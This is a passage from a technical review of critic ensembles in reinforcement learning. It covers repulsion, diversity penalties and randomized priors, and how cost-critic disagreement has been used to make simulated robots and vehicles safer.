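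k(w_i, w_j) = exp(−‖w_i − w_j‖² / h)

∇k(w_i, w_j) = (2/h)(w_j − w_i) k(w_i, w_j)

The number h sets the range of the push. The kernel is 1 for identical members and close to 0 for distant ones.

Suppose two critics differ only in their wetness weight, which dry-floor data do not constrain. The prior for this weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, so the pull towards zero is the weight divided by 9. Let h be 9.

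| The two weights | Kernel | Push apart | Pull towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| −1.57 and 1.57 | 0.33 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.333 |

Members that start at −0.5 and 0.5 move apart until they reach −1.57 and 1.57, where the push and the pull balance. At a wetness of 2, their predictions then differ by 6.3 percentage points. The members still agree about speed, because the data determine the speed weight to within about 0.1. For that weight, the pull is 100 times a member's distance from the best value, while the push is at most 0.22 times that distance.

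D'Angelo and Fortuin got better results by adjusting h during training to match the typical distance between members. If h always equals the squared distance between two members, they settle about one posterior standard deviation apart, whether the data determine the weight well or badly.

### What the proof covers

Pushing members apart has a Bayesian justification. Let ρ be the density of the members' weights and π the posterior. If every member moves in the direction ∇ log π − ∇ log ρ, members move from regions that hold too many of them, relative to π, to regions that hold too few. In continuous time, the movement stops only when ρ equals π. The push estimates ρ by centering a narrow kernel on each member's weights and summing the kernels, which gives an estimate of ∇ log ρ.

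D'Angelo and Fortuin show that this estimate becomes exact with infinitely many members, infinitely narrow bumps, and infinitely small training steps. Real ensembles are far from these conditions. The wetness weights of the two critics in the table settle at a standard deviation of about 1.6, while the posterior's is 3. Even an exact posterior would only reproduce the designer's prior for that weight, because dry floors contain no information about it.

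### Weights, features, gradients or predictions

The kernel can compare members' weights, their internal features, their predictions, or the gradients of those predictions with respect to the input, but each choice has its own weakness.

| What the push separates | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Weights | Different weights can give the same predictions |
| Features | The last layers can cancel the differences |
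| Input gradients | Members may differ near the recorded inputs but agree further away |
| Predictions | Members may differ only at the inputs chosen for the comparison |

A weakness of comparing weights is that critics with very different weights can make the same predictions. Suppose a critic has one hidden unit and predicts a × max(0, b × glare). A critic with a = 1 and b = 6 makes the same prediction for every floor as one with a = 6 and b = 1. But the distance between their weights is about 7.1, so a kernel with h = 9 has a value of only 0.004 and barely pushes them apart. Sheikh and Bölöni's regularizer, which makes the sizes of members' weights unequal, has a similar weakness.

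Experiments also favour pushing members' predictions apart over pushing their weights apart. D'Angelo and Fortuin trained 50 small networks to fit a curve, with data in two clusters. Pushing the weights apart left the networks too confident in the gap between the clusters, while pushing the predictions apart gave uncertainty close to that of a slow but accurate sampling method. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes an abandoned attempt to separate weights during fine-tuning. Distance between weights was not strongly correlated with differences in predictions, and a strong push often moved the weights to values that fitted the data worse. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) trains several last layers on one fixed network. These ensembles detected very unfamiliar images better when training reduced the correlation between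 predictions than when it separated the weights.

### Choosing where predictions should differ

The kernel compares two critics' predictions on a finite batch of inputs, because comparing them on every possible input is impossible. D'Angelo and Fortuin used batches of training data. Pushing predictions apart on such a batch can leave some weights unchanged. In the critic with one weight for speed and one for wetness, a push changes the wetness weight in proportion to the input's wetness. Dry floors have zero wetness, so a push on dry floors never changes that weight, however strong it is. It changes only the speed weight, about which the critics ought to agree. In a deep network, the effect can spread to other inputs because they share weights, as it did in the gap between the two clusters, but the designer doesn't control how far it spreads.

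On images, D'Angelo and Fortuin's results were mixed. Pushing the networks' predictions apart helped slightly when networks trained on clothing had to recognise handwritten digits as unfamiliar. On a harder task with colour photographs, it made disagreement a better detector of unfamiliar images, but a score based on the averaged prediction became worse at this, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to about 84.8%.

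In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) traced such problems to the choice of comparison inputs. They kept a trained image network fixed, gave it ten new last layers and pushed these layers' predictions apart on different sets of images. The table shows results for a network that recognises ten kinds of object. Calibration error is the gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy. The last two columns give the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

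| Where the push acts | Calibration error | Detecting scenes | Detecting textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.0% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| Training images | 5.7% | 44.7% | 42.0% |
| Photographs of 100 other kinds of object | 3.7% | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| A more varied set of photographs | 1.6% | 91.6% | 94.2% |
| Training images with shuffled patches | 0.6% | 85.9% | 87.4% |
| Nowhere (five separate networks) | 0.8% | 90.9% | 94.2% |

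Pushing members apart on the training images made detection of unfamiliar images worse than guessing, because it raised disagreement about familiar inputs. Pushing them apart on unlabelled photographs from other sources worked much better, and also helped detect kinds of image that weren't among those photographs. Separating the weights of the last layers made almost no difference.

Steger and colleagues recommend shuffled patches when no other images are available, because shuffling destroys an object's shape. Shuffling helped separate ambiguous handwritten digits from unfamiliar symbols, but both patch settings made it harder to detect scenes in the test above.

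For the delivery robot, the comparison inputs could be images of unfamiliar floors, and the engineers would not need to know how dangerous each floor is. Steger and colleagues warn that pushing the critics apart will not help if these inputs do not cover the conditions the system later encounters. If the engineers collect only images of carpets and gravel, the critics may still agree about water. The fixed network's features must also respond to water.

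More recent work keeps this general approach. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls the choice of comparison inputs a critical design decision. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) warns that several last layers trained on the same features and labels can learn similar functions, and adds a training term that encourages them to differ on inputs away from the training data.

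### Critics that respond differently to actions

In offline reinforcement learning, the policy may choose actions that nobody recorded. An and colleagues designed their diversified ensemble, EDAC, to make reward critics disagree about such actions. Suppose all critics agree about a recorded action a. If the action changes by a distance t in direction u, the variance of their predictions is approximately

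variance at a + tu ≈ t² uᵀVu

where V is the covariance matrix of the critics' gradients with respect to the action. If all the gradients are the same, V is zero and the critics agree about every nearby action.

EDAC therefore adds a penalty to the training loss at each recorded state and action:

penalty = η/(N − 1) × sum over pairs of cos(∇ₐQ_i, ∇ₐQ_j)

Here N is the number of critics and η sets the penalty's strength. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the robot controls its speed and steering, and each critic's gradient has a length of 10 percentage points per unit of action. If the gradients point evenly in all directions, an action half a unit from a recorded one in any direction has a spread of 3.5 points.

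An and colleagues tested EDAC on 18 sets of recordings of simulated running, hopping and walking. It scored 85.2 on average, compared with 84.5 for SAC-N, the same method without the diversity penalty. The main gain was that EDAC needed fewer critics. For hopping, it used 50, while SAC-N used 200 to 500. On one set of hopping recordings, the smaller ensemble cut memory use from 5.1 to 1.8 gigabytes and training time by 30%. In a task where a robotic hand turns a pen, with only 5,000 recorded transitions from human demonstrations, EDAC scored 52 and SAC-N scored 10.

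Another test shows why EDAC separates the critics' gradients instead of their predictions. On one set of walking recordings, An and colleagues trained critics to disagree about the recorded actions. At the strongest setting, the spread in predictions was 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones, compared with 1.2 and 10.5 for EDAC. EDAC reached a total reward of 5,236, while training for disagreement reached no more than 511 at any setting. The critics needed to disagree much more about unfamiliar actions than about familiar ones, so a large spread on both was not enough.

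EDAC's penalty applies only in recorded states. If the recorded data only show a robot driving straight on a dry floor, the penalty can make critics disagree about swerving there, but it does not directly make them disagree about driving straight on a wet floor.

### Bayesian last layers with repulsion

*Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) combines a small ensemble with training that pushes predictions apart. Each critic learns a normal distribution for the weights of its last layer instead of one fixed set. The method draws several sets of weights from every critic and uses the lowest resulting value estimate, so a few networks provide many estimates. Training fits the bootstrapped targets, keeps each distribution close to a prior, and rewards a large standard deviation among the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose in recorded states.

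On 15 sets of running, hopping and walking recordings, the new method scored 83.9 with two to five critics, while EDAC scored 82.9 with 10 to 50 critics. For one hopping task, the new method had 1.5 million parameters, compared with 13.7 million for EDAC and 135.8 million for SAC-N, but each round of training took about 30% longer than with EDAC.

The researchers also removed the push, or applied it to random actions. The table shows four of the nine sets of recordings in these tests, all with five critics or fewer.

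| Recordings | No push | Push at the policy's actions | Push at random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, from a partly trained agent | 70.0 | 69.2 | 0.5 |
| Walking, from a partly trained agent | 2.0 | 95.1 | 12.2 |
| Hopping, from a partly trained agent | 1.7 | 102.0 | 12.9 |
| Hopping, from an agent's whole training | 85.1 | 102.9 | 80.9 |

Pushing members apart was essential for some tasks and made no difference to others. Without the push, the method could still score 93.5 on the walking task with 20 critics and 100.9 on the first hopping task with 50, so the push mainly reduced the number of critics needed. Where the push was applied mattered at least as much as whether it was used, since pushing members apart at random actions ruined the running agent, which had done well without any push.

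The results were weaker on the ant mazes. With five to ten critics and independent targets, the method did better than implicit Q-learning on one maze dataset and worse on three. Ghasemipour and colleagues reported higher scores on all four with four critics and independent targets, without pushing the critics apart, although the two papers tuned their methods differently.

Yu and colleagues argue that their training loss leads to the true posterior because the variance of the estimates can be written as a sum of logarithms of Gaussian kernels. But D'Angelo and Fortuin's push fades as members move apart, and this loss does not reproduce that. The standard deviation of two estimates is half the distance between them, so rewarding a larger standard deviation pushes them apart equally hard at every distance. How far they separate then depends on the strength of the reward and on the rest of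 training. The benchmark results are stronger evidence for the method than the proof is.

### The cost of forced disagreement

Forced disagreement can make critics less accurate, even about things the data clearly show. If the robot controls only its speed, the gradients in EDAC's penalty can point only up or down, and the penalty is lowest when half the critics predict that risk rises with speed and half predict that it falls. Fitting the training data counteracts this, but a strong enough penalty would still make some critics get this simple and important relationship wrong.

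Pushing members apart on inputs outside the training data answers part of this objection. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* reports no loss of accuracy, and Steger and colleagues found almost none when they pushed predictions apart on unfamiliar photographs. But those photographs still affected confidence on familiar images. When they showed 100 other kinds of object, detection of textures improved by four points, and the calibration error on familiar images nearly quadrupled.

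False alarms are harder to avoid, because the critics are pushed apart whether or not an input is dangerous. If the comparison inputs include both wet tiles and new carpets, the critics will learn to disagree about both, and the robot will hesitate on each. Engineers can leave harmless floors out of the comparison set, or label them as safe and train on them, but either way they need to know which unfamiliar floors are harmless.

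The push also does not correct an error that the critics share. In the example with two critics, it moves one weight up and the other down by the same amount, so their mean does not change. As with random priors, the size of the warning depends on a setting the designer chose, here the strength of the push, rather than on the danger.

If engineers can simulate wet floors accurately, they should train the critics on the simulated costs instead of using repulsion. Repulsion is more useful when a simulator can produce realistic images of a hazard but cannot predict its consequences, for example when it renders water well but models sliding badly.

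### The closest test to a safety critic

None of the experiments above trained a critic to predict cost. The test closest to a safety application also used reward critics, but used their disagreement to decide whether a walking robot was ready to leave the simulator. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) vary one physical property at a time in simulation, such as the robot's mass or the friction of the ground. They train the critics normally on data from the original conditions and push them apart on data from the altered ones. They then measure the critics' variance on a few recordings from the real environment, made with a safe default policy. If the variance is too high, they add the altered data to the ordinary training data, widen the range of conditions, and repeat the process.

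The push has an unusual form. For each transition from the altered simulator, critic i incurs the penalty

exp(−(Q_i(s, a) − y_i)² / 2δ²)

where y_i is its own bootstrapped target. The penalty separates each critic from its target rather than from the other critics. With the researchers' δ of 0.01, it almost disappears once a critic is 0.05 away from its target, even if all the critics have moved 0.05 in the same direction. Disagreement therefore still depends on random differences between the critics.

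In a simulated task with a four-legged "ant", Danesh and colleagues increased the ant's mass in stages. Their critics consistently had higher variance for unfamiliar masses than for familiar ones. EDAC separated the two well after the first increase but seldom after the second. They also prove that changing the physics changes the correct value function, and conclude that the critics' variance will reliably reveal the change. The conclusion does not follow from the proof, because a critic given the same inputs makes the same predictions, whatever the correct values are.

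The final test used ANYmal, a real four-legged robot. When training varied the robot's simulated mass by up to 1 kg in either direction, the critics' variance on ten real recordings was too high, and the method rejected the policy. After the researchers widened the range to 3 kg and trained further, the variance fell below the threshold. They also widened the range of friction until the policy passed. The robot then carried a 3 kg load across concrete, carpet and resin-coated stone in 60-second trials without a failure. These trials don't show whether the rejected policy would have failed. They also tested changes in weight and friction, both of which the researchers had chosen to vary in simulation.

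## How well have ensembles and their remedies worked in safe reinforcement learning?

Plain ensembles of cost critics have made simulated agents safer, but mostly in conditions similar to those they were trained in. There is less evidence for the remedies. The main tests of using randomized priors to make agents cautious used critics that predict reward rather than cost, and so did the test of repulsion with walking robots. There appears to be no published test of anchors or repulsion in cost critics.

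### A safety margin based on disagreement

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the spread of plain cost critics can make a policy safer. Their method, conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), keeps an upper confidence bound on cost, the critics' mean plus k times their spread, within the cost limit. The critics differ only in their starting weights and learn from independent targets.

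The researchers first added this bound to a standard method that had badly underestimated costs and often exceeded its cost limit. With k set to 2, the bound was roughly an upper limit on the costs they measured in test runs, and the policy stayed within its cost limit more reliably.

In the full method, setting k to 0, which removes the margin and leaves only the critics' mean, led to many more violations. On two navigation tasks, in which a simulated robot must reach the right button while avoiding obstacles, the agent never settled on a policy that stayed within the limit. Raising k generally lowered costs, but too large a k also limited the reward.

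These ablations show that a margin helps, but not that disagreement is the best basis for one. A designer could also make the delivery robot more cautious by lowering its cost limit from 0.05 to 0.04, which requires only one critic. A margin based on disagreement should do better if it is wide only where the critics lack data, but Wu and colleagues did not compare it with a lower cost limit.

The number of critics mattered less. Larger ensembles generally had lower costs, most clearly on a difficult task with a simulated car, but the results didn't depend much on ensemble size. This could be because the critics' errors were strongly correlated, or because a few nearly independent critics were already enough.

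CAL also changes how strongly the policy reacts to the bound. It replaces the usual penalty weight λ with

max(0, λ − b × (d − cautious estimate))

where d is the cost limit and b sets the strength of the correction. Suppose λ is 1, b is 10 and the limit is 0.05. The weight rises to 1.3 if the cautious estimate is 0.08 and falls to 0.7 if it is 0.02. This correction acts at once, whereas λ itself changes slowly, so the policy swings less around the limit. Without it, performance oscillated severely.

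A steadier policy visits a narrower range of states, so the critics soon have plenty of data about them. In the two tasks that Wu and colleagues examined, the spread of the critics' estimates fell towards zero during training and the upper confidence bound approached the measured cost, so the convergence was justified. But the researchers did not measure the spread in states that the policy avoided, where collapse would matter.

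CAL was also tested on a real advertising platform, where a policy that could change only once a week set bids for 47,244 advertisers. The constraint was each advertiser's target return on spending. In the fourth week, CAL had a violation rate of 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and brought in more than twice the payments of the best of them. Such evidence from outside simulation is rare, but the other methods differ from CAL in more than their critics, so the test does not isolate the value of the ensemble.

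### Too little caution when costs are rare

The upper confidence bound worked less well on a navigation task with sparse costs. Early in training, it did not exceed the measured cost, even though the critics had seen little data and should have been most uncertain. Wu and colleagues suggest this happened because sparse costs are difficult to learn from.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem with a different kind of ensemble. Their method, constrained optimistic exploration Q-learning (COX-Q), estimates cost with five quantile critics. On navigation tasks, the critics underestimated costs early in training, and the agent exceeded its cost limit both while collecting data and in tests. The bias later shrank to about zero. The other methods they compared, including CAL, remained too cautious or unstable.

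Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, rather than exploration, is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse. They suggest replaying informative transitions more often or relabeling old experience to make more of it useful. Either method could help a robot learn from its few recorded collisions, but wouldn't add information about a wet floor that was never recorded.

This failure comes at a bad time for any robot that learns outside a simulator. The robot needs the most protection at the start, when its policy is poor, but the critics may not yet have seen enough costs to predict any. Both studies could measure the bias only by running the policy many times in simulation and recording what happened.

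### Fewer collisions in simulated traffic

COX-Q also uses its critics to control exploration. While collecting data, it shifts the policy's chosen action in a direction expected to increase reward. If the predicted cost is already above the limit, it looks for a direction that should also reduce cost. For this step it uses an optimistic cost estimate, in which each predicted quantile is the critics' mean minus three times their spread. Disagreement among the critics can therefore make an action more attractive to explore, the reverse of its role in CAL.

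To contain the risk, COX-Q limits the size of the shift. If a shift would increase the predicted cost, it can be at most

(d − mean predicted cost) / (increase in predicted cost per unit of shift)

Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 0.05, a mean predicted cost of 0.03 and a predicted increase of 0.1 per unit of shift. The largest allowed shift is then 0.2 units. But if every critic underestimates the cost by 0.02, the true cost is already at the limit and the robot should not shift its action. The calculation uses only the mean, so the spread of the critics' predictions does not reduce the shift. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not effectively control the cost of data collection when the critics' estimates are unreliable.

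They tested COX-Q in three simulated traffic scenarios, with 2,000 runs in each. The table compares it with CAL and ORAC, an earlier optimistic exploration method that they fitted with the same kind of quantile critics. A vehicle timed out if it did not reach its goal within 60 seconds. Unsafe events in training are collisions and departures from the road.

| Scenario and outcome | CAL | ORAC with quantile critics | COX-Q |
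|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking: test collisions | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Overtaking: test timeouts | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Overtaking: unsafe events in training | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection: test collisions | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| Intersection: test timeouts | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Intersection: unsafe events in training | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction: test collisions | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| T-junction: test timeouts | 17 | 86 | 5 |
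| T-junction: unsafe events in training | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

COX-Q collided less often than CAL in every scenario, but it also had more unsafe events during training. ORAC with quantile critics also had fewer test collisions than CAL, which suggests that changing the critic accounts for part of the improvement. The vehicle timed out in 44% of ORAC's overtaking runs, which makes its low number of collisions there less impressive.

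Each driving policy came from a single training run. The 2,000 tests measure how that policy performs, but not how much the result would change if it were retrained. Even for these particular policies, the difference between 12 and 23 collisions at the intersection is slightly less than two standard errors.

The comparison may also put CAL at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues updated its networks once per step of experience, while Wu and colleagues updated them 20 times per step on most tasks. Li and colleagues explain that frequent updates made CAL too cautious when each cost was either 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues had used a less sparse cost, the robot's speed, on their walking and running tasks.

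These results also do not show that the critics had useful diversity. In the driving tests, the critics had separate heads but shared most of their layers, and they learned from a shared target of pooled quantiles. The test runs began from random states but used the same scenarios as training, so they did not include a new kind of hazard.

Li and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the reliability of the spread. They warn that highly correlated gradients may reduce the critics' diversity on inputs just outside the training data. They suggest that randomized priors, or an ensemble whose members represent the distribution of outcomes in different ways, might help, but they tested neither.

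### Familiar obstacles in new places

Kwon and colleagues tested cost critics on tasks that differed from training in a controlled way. Their agent keeps its weights fixed after training and adapts by taking a record of its earlier runs as input. Its shield compares the remaining budget with the highest output of its four critics, which all take the same latent as input.

In three navigation tasks, goals and obstacles were near the centre of the area during training and near the edges during testing. The agent could not sense goals or obstacles from a distance, so it had to learn their positions from experience. In two running tasks, the change was much smaller, because the target speeds in testing were new but came from the same range as in training.

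The shield worked best in a simple navigation task called the dark room and with a simulated four-legged "ant". In the dark room, it reduced the mean cost from 1.66 to 0.87 and raised the mean return from 0.62 to 0.90. For the ant, the cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34 and the return rose from 248 to 324.

In the other two navigation tasks, with a point-shaped robot and a car, the shielded agent at first had higher costs than the same agent without a shield. It also earned more reward. Its costs were lower from the third run with the robot and the second with the car, by an average of 25% and 20% respectively. For the delivery robot, the first run on a new floor may be the one that matters, and taking the maximum of four critics did not reduce costs when the agent knew least about its surroundings.

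The benefit also depended on the budget. Averaged over a range of budgets, the shield reduced costs by 44% in the dark room and 74% for the ant, but by only 2% for the point robot and 1% for the car. Most violations occurred at budgets close to zero, where even a small underestimate can make the agent exceed the budget.

On the second running task, a simulated "half-cheetah", the shield cut the mean cost from 1.84 to 0.35 but also lowered the return from 253 to 154. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the world model's large prediction error made the critics too cautious. Their own measurements give some reason to doubt this. The error was the largest of the five tasks, but the critics were the least sensitive to changes in the latent. Multiplying the error by the sensitivity gives an effect on predicted cost of about 0.04, the smallest of the five.

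Kwon and colleagues also prove a bound on how the safety margin changes after one step. The margin is the remaining budget minus the predicted future cost. It can shrink by no more than the sum of two errors:

1. The amount by which the critics' prediction falls short of the observed cost plus their prediction for the next state.
2. The largest change in predicted cost that the world model's prediction error could cause.

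The bound depends on the critics' predictions, so it does not rule out a shared error. If all four critics predict zero cost before and after the robot rolls onto a wet floor, and the robot has not yet collided with anything, the first error is zero. The shortfall appears only when the robot collides. In a related check, the maximum prediction was high enough about 70% of the time in the dark-room and half-cheetah tasks and about 90% of the time in the others. Even a rate of 100% would show only that the predictions were consistent from one step to the next.

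The experiments do not isolate the benefit of having four critics. Kwon and colleagues varied how strictly the shield filtered actions, how many actions it considered and several parts of the training process, but the ablations they list do not change the number of critics. The agent had also met this kind of obstacle in training, so the experiments tested familiar hazards in new places.

### Does disagreement respond to missing data?

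Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) tested this directly with cost critics in *BCPPO*. BCPPO trains five critics with different starting weights. Each time it uses a batch of data, a random mask makes each critic ignore each transition with 20% probability.

The masks do little to vary the critics' training data, because the method redraws them for every batch. After three passes over the data, the probability that a critic has never trained on a given transition is only 0.2³, or 0.8%. In ordinary bootstrap resampling, each critic never trains on about 37% of the transitions.

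Every critic also trains on the same targets, which come from a separate network that predicts the cost of the next state, so the critics' disagreement about later states cannot propagate back through training. BCPPO sets a minimum spread of only 0.000001, which prevents numerical problems but does not create useful disagreement.

The policy pays a penalty for choosing actions on which the critics disagree. Hou and colleagues derive it from a formula for pricing financial options, which gives the expected amount by which a normally distributed quantity exceeds a reference level. They set the level at

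K = mean + c₀ × spread

Because K moves with the mean, the mean cancels out. With their default c₀ of about 1.8, the expected excess is simply

0.0145 × spread

They then multiply this by 0.15, so the full penalty is about 0.0022 times the spread. For the delivery robot, a spread of 10 percentage points would add only about 0.02 points to the cost term, before BCPPO rescales it. The financial formula provides an interpretation and a coefficient, but no information beyond the spread itself.

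Hou and colleagues compared BCPPO with six other methods on five tasks, using an artificial cost with occasional large spikes. They measured each policy's mean return and its cost in the worst 5% of test runs, which was a single run out of 20. No other method beat BCPPO on both measures in any task, and on an object-pushing task BCPPO matched or beat every other method on both. Most tasks showed a trade-off between return and cost. On the simulated ant task, BCPPO had a return of 1,287, while another method reached 4,574 and still kept its worst-run cost well below the limit.

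Removing the disagreement penalty from BCPPO had mixed effects. With the penalty, BCPPO had a higher return on one navigation task, a lower worst-run cost on another, and a better average return and cost on a hopping task, where results varied widely between training runs. Ten critics gave no clear improvement over five. The disagreement penalty has an effect only when the policy's mean-cost penalty is active, which it was in 0.1% of the recorded updates on the ant task. Disagreement can therefore explain very little of BCPPO's behaviour on that task.

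A separate experiment gives better evidence about the critics themselves. Hou and colleagues took 15 fixed policies and retrained their critics after removing a region of the training data. For comparison, they removed equal amounts of data without targeting that region. They measured how well the spread distinguished states in the missing region from others.

Removing the region from the training data made it more likely that the critics' estimates had a larger spread for a state from that region than for a state from elsewhere. The probability rose by 17 percentage points in one comparison and 10 in another. Relative to critics trained on artificially noisy targets, the increases were still 13 and 11 points. The critics therefore responded to the gap in the data, not just to less data or noisier labels.

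This is encouraging because the critics used a shared target and had no anchors, priors or repulsion. But the test measured whether the critics could detect missing data, not whether their estimates were safe. Hou and colleagues report that the size of the spread does not generally track prediction error, and warn that "agreement can reflect shared bias". Given their results, a cautious estimate could rise on a wet floor but remain far below the true risk.

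BCPPO discards the critics after training and keeps only the policy. Even if the critics' disagreement were a good warning sign, the delivery robot could not use it when it meets a wet floor after training. Discarding the critics saves computation, but it limits the method to making the policy more cautious in the states it visits during training.

The receding-horizon critics of Ju and colleagues are more useful in this respect because their predictions disagreed more on uneven ground. They also learn from recorded failures instead of bootstrapping, so they avoid errors passed back from later states.

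Hou and colleagues also describe two other ways of using an ensemble. Uncertainty-Aware Safety Propagation Critics (2026) combines the mean and spread of the ensemble's predictions into a cautious estimate. When it judges an action safe, it extends that judgement to similar actions. This could reduce unnecessary caution, but if the critics share a mistake, it could also spread that mistake to similar actions. RACER (2024), a method for fast driving, focuses on the worst outcomes predicted by an ensemble of return critics, so its caution reflects both chance and missing data.

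### Randomized priors on a highway

The most direct tests of randomized priors for caution come from simulated driving. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained ten critics to control a truck on a three-lane highway. Each critic had its own target network and a randomized prior with a β of 50. Each new transition had a 50% chance of entering each critic's memory, so the critics learned from different subsets of the data.

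These critics predicted reward, including penalties for collisions and for driving too close to other vehicles. The researchers measured uncertainty by dividing the spread of the predictions by their mean. On ordinary test runs, this ratio settled at about 0.01 for the chosen action, so they set a threshold of 0.02. The truck could choose only among actions below the threshold. If no action was below it, the truck stayed in its lane and braked hard.

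They then staged situations that had not occurred in training. In one, the truck was travelling at 25 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle, with slower traffic blocking the next lane. In training, the other vehicles had desired speeds of 15 to 35 metres per second. Keeping the same speed was the best action according to the critics' mean prediction, and would have caused a collision. But when the stopped vehicle came within the 200-metre range of the truck's sensors, the uncertainty exceeded the threshold and the truck braked in time.

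The truck needed the early warning to stop in time. At its gentle braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, it would have needed about 310 metres to stop. Hard braking at 4 metres per second squared reduced this to about 80 metres. A standard agent with a single network also braked, but too late.

In another situation, a slow vehicle blocked the truck while a vehicle in the next lane approached from behind at 55 metres per second. The single-network agent changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble also predicted the highest reward for changing lanes, but with an uncertainty above 0.025. The uncertainty was only 0.015 for staying in the lane and braking gently, so the truck did that until the fast vehicle had passed.

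Oncoming traffic produced a much stronger warning, with uncertainty above 0.2. In the lane-change example, a slightly higher threshold might have allowed the dangerous action. Both collisions were single staged cases, so they show that the warning can work but not how often it does.

### The same method at an intersection

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) tested the method more systematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*. They again used ten critics with randomized priors, but set β to 1 and the uncertainty threshold to 0.2. The values of β differ partly because the rewards differ in scale. A successful crossing earned a reward of 1, whereas the truck on the highway could accumulate a discounted return of almost 100.

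The car had to cross traffic in which vehicles had desired speeds of 8 to 12 metres per second. In 100 test runs, the trained ensemble still had occasional collisions without the uncertainty threshold, but none with it. This result is useful, but zero collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

In one of the collisions, the uncertainty rose well before the crash, while the car was making the wrong decisions. Hoel and colleagues attribute such warnings to situations too rare to affect training much. The trainable networks get little training in those states to offset their random priors, so their disagreement remains high. The method may therefore help in rarely seen situations within the training range as well as in situations outside it.

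The researchers then increased the speed of the other vehicles to as much as 20 metres per second. Without the threshold, the car collided because the ensemble predicted that it would cross before the faster vehicles arrived. The threshold prevented most of these collisions, and the car used its fallback action in more runs as the traffic became faster.

Testing the same ensemble with and without the threshold isolates the effect of the safety rule better than the highway study does. But the fallback action allowed harder braking than the ordinary actions, so some of the benefit may come from that. Its acceleration limit was 10 metres per second squared instead of 5, and it had no limit on how abruptly acceleration could change.

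Neither study isolates the value of the priors. The standard agent had one network, while the ensemble had ten networks, different data samples, random priors and a different way of exploring. To measure what the priors add, researchers would also have to train an ensemble of ten critics without them and give both ensembles the same safety rule.

### Would these warnings work for cost?

The driving studies' measure of uncertainty, the spread divided by the mean, would need to change for a cost critic. It works poorly when the mean is close to zero, as it should be on a safe floor. If three critics predict collision risks of 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.03% on a dry floor, their predictions are practically the same, but the ratio is 0.41, twice the threshold from the intersection study. A robot using that rule would stop on some of its safest floors. An upper confidence bound avoids this problem because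 it adds the spread to the mean instead of dividing by it.

The driving tests also used hazards that produced clearly unusual values in the critics' inputs. The highway networks received each surrounding vehicle's speed relative to the truck, divided by 20. With the truck travelling at 25 metres per second, ordinary traffic ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 on this scale, while the stopped vehicle was at −1.25 and the speeding one at 1.5. A wet floor may change only a few pixels, or none, so a randomized prior could give a much weaker warning.

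The literature lacks a withheld-hazard test, like the one with ramps, that compares plain, anchored, prior-based and repulsive ensembles of cost critics trained on the same data. Wu et al. and Li et al. compared predicted costs with actual costs, but only for the ensemble as a whole. Their results show whether the combined estimate was too low, but not how strongly the members' errors were correlated.

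### The studies compared

The table sets out what each study tested. The highway and intersection ensembles predict reward, and the others predict cost.

| Method | Source of diversity | Target rule | Test on unseen hazards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | Starting weights | Independent | None | Far fewer violations with a margin based on the spread than with no margin |
| COX-Q | Separate critics; in driving, separate heads on shared layers | Shared, from pooled quantiles | None | Fewer test collisions than CAL in three traffic scenarios, with one training run per policy |
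| Latent Q-barrier shield | Separate critics on one shared latent | Shared, maximum of two randomly chosen critics | Familiar obstacles in new positions | Lower costs after the first few runs, but higher costs at first on two tasks |
| BCPPO | Starting weights and random masks | Shared, from a separate network | States from a region removed from the data | Spread helped identify the missing region; the disagreement penalty had mixed effects |
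| Highway ensemble | Randomized priors, starting weights and data samples | Independent | Stopped, speeding and oncoming vehicles | Avoided collisions in two staged situations where a single network crashed |
| Intersection ensemble | Randomized priors, starting weights and data samples | Independent | Faster traffic | The threshold and fallback prevented most collisions |
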